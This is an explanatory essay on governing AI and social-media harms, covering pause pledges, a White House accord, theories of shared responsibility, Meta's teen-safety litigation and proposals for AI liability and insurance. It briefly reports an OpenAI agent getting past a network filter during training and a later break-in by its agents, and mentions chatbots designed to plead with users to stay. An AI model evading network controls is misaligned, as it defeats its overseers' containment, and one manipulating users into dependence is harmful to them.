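In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

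The argument for the change is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. As an invented example, suppose a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of a disaster and each of three less careful rivals adds 1 point, for a total of 3.5. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to 3 points. But if its customers and researchers move to the rivals and raise each rival's contribution by 0.2 points, the total becomes 3.6, higher than before the pause. If they raise it by only 0.1 points each, the total is 3.3 and the pause still helps. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

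Under the new condition, however, Anthropic no longer promises to stop when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a lead is significant. SB 53 would not prevent such a change, because a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

OpenAI paused parts of its work twice later in 2026, after problems with its own systems. In August it stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter, the company announced a much wider halt to training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). So a developer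 is sometimes willing to stop, but these pauses came after the failures, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

#### Pacing and the White House accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way around the problem of stopping alone in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

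Admitting evaluators is the easiest step to begin with, since a company can do it even if its rivals do not. A coordinated slowdown requires every leading company to believe that the others are keeping to it. Competition law may also prevent a slowdown, because governments normally forbid rivals to agree on how much they will produce.

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

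The accord brings outside auditors to companies across the country at least a year before Illinois requires them. It may also help prepare the auditing industry that California's lawmakers thought was missing. But unlike the Illinois law, the accord does not guarantee auditors access to documents, pay that doesn't depend on the result, or a published report. A company that dismissed its auditor would break the accord but not federal law or, until 2028, any of the three state laws.

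## Who is held responsible under each framing

Laws on frontier models place duties on a few companies that anyone can name in advance. It is harder to say who is responsible for a diffuse harm, because when each contribution is too small to notice, it is unclear who did wrong, or whether anyone did. Philosophers discussed this puzzle long before social media, and American courts faced a version of it in 2026.

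### Contributions too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a dial on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the effect of any single turn, but after all of them he is in severe pain. In a second case, which Parfit called the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

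Parfit argued that an act can be wrong, even if nobody can notice its effects, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, if the person knows this and expects enough others to take part. In his view, people who disagree make a mistake in moral arithmetic by ignoring effects that nobody can notice and judging each act alone.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan defended a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He argued that if a thousand turns of the dial cause agony, some of them must make a difference that the victim can feel. Suppose the victim notices only every hundredth turn. A torturer who doesn't know the position of the dial has a 1% chance of causing a jump in pain worth a hundred turns, so his expected harm is one turn's worth.

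The company in the opening example, whose feed slightly worsens the mood of 50 million users, causes the whole harm itself, however small each user's share, unlike Parfit's harmless torturers, who each cause only a small part of it. Parfit's case better describes the users, who each make an app a little harder for their friends to leave, as the collective-trap experiment suggests, and rival platforms that each take part of a teenager's evening. Unlike the torturers, though, users get something good out of the app and seldom know about the harm, while a company that has studied its own product may know a great deal about it.

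### Many hands

Responsibility for a harm can be hard to assign to any one person inside a company. For example, a researcher might find that night-time notifications reduce teenagers' sleep and report it to a manager, who keeps the notifications to meet a growth target that an executive set without reading the report. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials.

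Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing, and blaming only the organisation, because that gives its members no reason to behave differently. He also rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. By his standard, the manager in this example is the most clearly at fault, and the executive has to explain why the report never reached her.

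### Duties without blame

Iris Marion Young, also a political theorist, considered injustices that can arise without anyone breaking a rule. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and cannot find another she can afford near her work. Her landlord, the estate agents and her employer may all treat her decently, yet their ordinary dealings can leave her close to homelessness.

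Young contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns responsibility for past harm to the person whose action caused it and who has no excuse. Young keeps this model for people who have done wrong. Under her "social connection model", everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a duty to change them, even if they deserve no blame. They can meet this duty only by acting together, and their shares depend on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise. For a harmful feed, the company would have the largest share, but advertisers, schools, parents and users would also have one.

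In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that if people have a duty to fix an injustice and do nothing for ten years, they have failed in that duty, so it seems odd to say that nobody can blame them. The objection is persuasive, and a supporter of Young's model can accept it. People may be blameless for taking part at first, but they become blameworthy if they persistently fail to act, especially if they have the most power.

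### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that the usual division of AI's dangers into accidents and misuse concentrates on the last step before the damage. They add a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes the incentives around it and how those incentives shape the way people build and use AI.

For example, AI might help a country find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles. The rival could fear losing them in a surprise attack and become more willing to launch first. War could follow even though the software worked correctly and its owner never intended to attack. Incentives can also contribute to accidents and misuse. In the pathogen case, the developer might have cut its tests short because a competitor was about to release a similar model. The attacker is still a murderer and the developer may still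 be negligent, but punishing them would leave the next developer under the same pressure.

A structural explanation identifies who could change the incentives, often governments or companies acting together, but does not by itself establish who is responsible. Young's model explains why those able to change the incentives have a duty to do so.

### From a diffuse harm to a claim about design

Courts mostly use the liability model, which works badly for diffuse harm. In an ordinary negligence case, a plaintiff has to show a more than 50% chance that the defendant's carelessness caused her own injury. In the earlier example of distress in a population of ten million, the change to the feed caused almost 60,000 of the 287,000 cases. If nothing distinguishes those cases from the rest, each person has only about a 21% chance of having been made ill by the change. All 287,000 could lose in court,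 including those the change did make ill.

An exposure has to more than double the risk before it is the more likely cause of an average case. Among the girls in the British study of 14-year-olds, depression was 2.65 times as common in heavy users as in light users. If the whole difference were causal, social media would account for 62% of the cases among heavy users (1.65 of every 2.65), but researchers dispute that assumption. A plaintiff can strengthen her case with evidence about herself, such as when she started using social media and whether her symptoms followed.

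American plaintiffs also had to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers therefore sued over features the companies had designed, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, likes and filters that alter faces. According to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026), California's lawyer told jurors that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm.

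The states also accused Meta of misleading the public about risks that its own research had found. This brought the case under consumer-protection law, which usually lets a state sue over a deceptive practice without proving which teenagers it made ill. Courts can base penalties on the number of violations. If a law allows $2,500 per violation and a court counts each of 2 million teenage accounts as one, the penalty could reach $5 billion. Meta said in a court filing that it could face as much as $1.4 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), though legal experts thought such a sum unlikely or impossible.

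This strategy solves the problem of proof by changing what the plaintiffs have to prove. A jury can find that a company hid a risk without deciding how large the risk was, so these cases do not resolve the dispute over social media's effect on teenagers' mental health.

### The Los Angeles and New Mexico cases

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as KGM, in the first case of its kind to reach a verdict. Meta was to pay $4.2 million and Google, which owns YouTube, $1.8 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies have appealed.

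Four million dollars is very little for Meta, but thousands of similar cases are pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount from Meta, it would owe $12.6 billion. One contested verdict is weak evidence of what other juries would do, though, and most of the cases may never reach a jury. Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit* reports that the next two teenagers' cases ended in settlement or withdrawal, and that a school district settled with all the companies it had sued. In October, Meta settled with two more teenagers as their trial was beginning, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant expected to face the jury (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026).

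New Mexico brought its own case against Meta under state law. Outlook India (2026) reports that the state won a $375 million penalty for thousands of violations and another $567 million in a second phase, or $942 million in all. The court also ordered safety measures, including a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18. Meta is challenging the judgment. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case was about privacy and Meta's handling of hate speech. Including that award in the child-safety total would overstate the courts' response to teenage distress, making the total about 27 times as large.

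### Meta's settlement with the states

A federal trial of the states' claims opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled on 26 August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held a hearing and approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, though some reports that day described approval as pending.

News reports give different totals and different numbers of states because they count different things. Texas negotiated its own settlement of about $1 billion, which Meta includes in its figures but most of the attorneys general leave out. Only Florida and New Mexico stayed out entirely. PPC Land's *meta blocks teens from facebook and instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payment schedules.

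| Figure in the reports | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 29 states | Those that sued Meta together in 2023 |
| 47 states | Those in the joint settlement |
| 48 states | The 47 and Texas |
| 51 attorneys general | The 47 states, Washington, D.C. and three territories |
| 52 attorneys general | The 51 and Texas |
| $16.7 billion | Ten yearly payments, if Meta has to make them in full |
| $17.1 to $17.2 billion | The same, with $459 million for older privacy claims and $75 million for legal costs |
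| About $18 billion | The same, with Texas |

Meta must pay about $12.2 billion of the $17.2 billion whatever happens. That is $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts". Meta's shares rose by about 1% on the day.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing in the agreement, which sets no precedent. The agreement consists mainly of promises about the future, so it is closer to Young's model than to the liability model, although Meta made those promises under the threat of a jury verdict. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and the apps will lock them out between midnight and 6am unless a parent decides otherwise. Time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes does not count towards the limit. An independent auditor will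 report to the states.

Arturo Béjar, the former Meta employee who surveyed teenagers on Instagram, testified at the trial. He told Arab News that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" and compared the daily limit to rationing cigarettes. His criticism is fair for harms that depend on what teenagers see, such as diet videos, because they can still watch two hours of them a day. It matters less for lost sleep, which the night-time block addresses directly.

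### Payments that depend on rivals

Meta has to pay about $5 billion of the settlement only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent time limits and age checks, and if those with annual profits above $10 billion also pay the states matching sums. If the companies accept the time limits, Meta's own rules become stricter. The limit for each app falls to one hour, while the total stays at two hours, and the night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am. Both rules then last ten years instead of five.

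Meta (2026) says that when one app restricts teenagers, "they simply move to another". The company has an interest in saying so, but there is independent evidence for it. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* describes a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* that used records from the Android phones of 1,803 young people. Meta's apps took up about a fifth of their social media time. A two-hour limit on Meta's apps would have affected 7.7% of the young people, while the same limit across Meta's apps, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube combined would have affected 63.1%. The lead author and a co-author have served as expert witnesses in social media lawsuits, and the records go back to 2020, when these apps were somewhat different.

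The condition therefore treats the harm as a collective problem, in which each company loses users if it acts alone. Like Parfit's torturers, each can say that its own restraint would change little. But this is not true of every feature. Meta itself said that it made sense to block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, whatever its rivals did. A company can therefore be fully responsible for some harms and share responsibility for others.

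In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, platform law specialist Daphne Keller (2026) objects to how the condition works. She calls the $5 billion a "bounty" that a company offers state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and she found no precedent for it. TikTok copied the idea a month later, agreeing to pay Alabama $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

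These terms could distort the states' judgement. An attorney general who thinks a different rule would protect teenagers better on YouTube loses money by insisting on it, because Meta's payment depends on rivals accepting rules equivalent to its own. The settlement also excludes AI chatbots from the products that can count as new competitors, so it would not require chatbot companies to join if teenagers moved from Instagram to chatbots.

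By early November neither YouTube nor TikTok had accepted Meta's terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, still intends to pursue both, along with Snapchat and the games platform Roblox. He said in an interview reported in Schatz's *Connecticut AG*, "This is the whole industry."

### When the damage exceeds what anyone can pay

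The catastrophic framing makes it much easier to identify the people responsible, but harder to make them pay for the damage. Suppose a pathogen made with an AI model's help killed a million people. At $10 million a life, a value similar to those American agencies use, the damage would be $10 trillion, or about 50 years of Meta's revenue. The developer would go bankrupt after paying a tiny fraction of that, and if everybody died, no court would exist to hold it liable.

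A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, while it still has the money.

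Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 0.001% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion.

| | Chance | Damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.001% | $10 trillion | $100 million |

Ordinary compensation makes the developer liable for only $1 million of the $101 million in expected damage. To cover the other $100 million, a court would have to add $10 billion in damages if the accident happened, because the accident has a 1% chance of happening. The developer would then gain by spending up to $101 million to remove both risks.

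Weil also wants courts to treat work on advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, a company that tests its model and finds a danger creates evidence against itself, which discourages testing. The privacy organisation EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research in their case against it, and other companies could conclude that it is safer not to do any. A company that has to pay regardless of what it knew has more reason to look for dangers.

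US courts would resist awards as large as Weil's proposal requires. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional, and in this example they are a hundred times the compensation. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct.

The other difficulty is estimating such a tiny probability. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0001%, the extra damages would fall to $1 billion, and nobody could show which figure was right. A supporter can reply that ordinary law already uses a figure of zero, which is probably further from the truth. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would be a difficult test. It injured nobody, so ordinary damages would be modest, and a court would have to judge how close the same failure came to something much worse.

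### The case for compulsory insurance

Weil's method still fails if the developer cannot pay the larger award. A start-up with $500 million could pay only about a twentieth of a $10.1 billion judgment. Governments could therefore require developers to carry insurance before they release a dangerous model, as drivers must insure their cars. With a 1% chance of a $10.1 billion claim, a fair premium would be $101 million plus the insurer's costs, paid in advance. If better safeguards halved the risk, the premium should fall by about $50 million. The insurer would also have a financial reason to inspect those safeguards.

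The US government has had a similar arrangement for nuclear power since 1957. Each operator of a large reactor has to buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators contribute up to a limit. Every operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The condition in Meta's settlement also depends on what competitors do, but it offers money to officials, whereas the nuclear rule makes competitors pay for one another's accidents.

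Insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes. They might charge far too much, refuse to cover the risk, or copy one another's guesses. A single failure in a widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which insurers try to avoid. The nuclear scheme began with little experience of accidents, so insurance can be possible without much data. But that scheme also limits what the industry owes, and the public bears any loss above the limit. A cap on AI liability would have the same effect. Insurance can make developers more careful about disasters that cost billions, but it does little about those that cost trillions, which still require preventive rules.

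### Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone answerable

Critics of the systemic framing can argue that it spreads blame so widely that no one is held responsible. If users, parents, advertisers, rivals and governments all contributed to a harm, each can blame the others. Meta's statement that its protections need its competitors' help could become such an excuse.

Courts have experience dividing shared responsibility unequally. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES while pregnant to sue several manufacturers, although she could not tell which one had made the pills. Each company that could not prove it had not made them would pay according to its share of the market. By that method, a company with a fifth of teenagers' social media time might pay a fifth of the damages. Time is a poor measure of harm, since an hour of messages from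 friends may do good, but the principle prevents each company from avoiding liability by pointing to the others.

The objection is stronger when it concerns individuals. The settlement binds Meta as a company, and no executive has to admit or explain anything. Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, but the settlement ended the trial first. Thompson would see this as blaming the organisation while the people inside it escape blame. The states may reasonably have preferred quick changes to a long trial and an appeal, but they gave up a public account of who had decided what.

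### Companies' power and users' choices

Others think the systemic framing exaggerates how much companies control people. They argue that nobody forces a teenager to open TikTok, and that many people enjoy it. Google, Meta and TikTok make a similar argument in their lawsuits against the California law on under-16s, which will bar "addictive" feeds and autoplay from January 2027. They say the law overrides parents' choices and violates free speech. Google adds that recommendations help young people find videos suited to their age, and that autoplay is already off by default for YouTube users under 18.

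The average effects of social media are small enough to give this argument some force, and the Los Angeles verdict does not refute it. California jurors only have to find that a company's negligence was a substantial factor in one person's illness, and other causes may have mattered as much. But a company can be responsible for a design without having complete control. If it makes the default setting worse and most people keep it, the company has changed what happens to them, even though each could have switched it off. Meta's settlement addresses the worry about parents better than the California law does because the settlement lets parents lift the time limit.

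### Dangerous companies as guardians

In the catastrophic framing, the people who understand the danger best often work for the companies that create it. These companies' chief executives warn about extinction, write their own safety frameworks and sign accords with presidents. Critics suspect that this gives the riskiest companies authority as protectors of the public and helps them shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Companies have also changed their pledges to pause, which makes the suspicion easier to understand.

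An industry's experts can be right about its dangers, and governments have long needed chemists and nuclear engineers to write safety rules. A warning from a company that profits from AI may even be somewhat more credible when it invites stricter regulation. Support for licensing is weak evidence of sincerity, though, because licences can also keep competitors out. Support for strict liability or compulsory insurance would be stronger evidence, since large companies have the most to lose in court. Insurers would also judge safety themselves and lose money if they were wrong, whereas an auditor chosen by the developer is paid either way.

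### Ordinary harm under a catastrophic standard

A related worry is that the catastrophic framing makes it easier to excuse everyday damage. A company that has met every requirement for preventing mass death may present itself as responsible, and the public may pay less attention to a chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier. The state laws on frontier models encourage this impression because they cover only large single incidents.

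Weil's proposal partly avoids the problem because it depends on ordinary lawsuits. A court must first find that a smaller harm occurred before it can add damages for a catastrophe that did not. But the extra damages would apply only to harms that might have become catastrophes, so a company would still owe far more for a near miss in a laboratory than for making a million people dependent on its chatbot.

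The frontier laws do not prevent a state from suing over that dependence as it sued Meta over Instagram. Its lawyers would look for a design choice, such as making a chatbot plead with users to stay, and for internal research that the company had hidden. Tong distinguishes frontier AI companies from social media platforms but sees much overlap. When asked whether the states would bring a joint case against AI developers, he pointed to an open inquiry into OpenAI.
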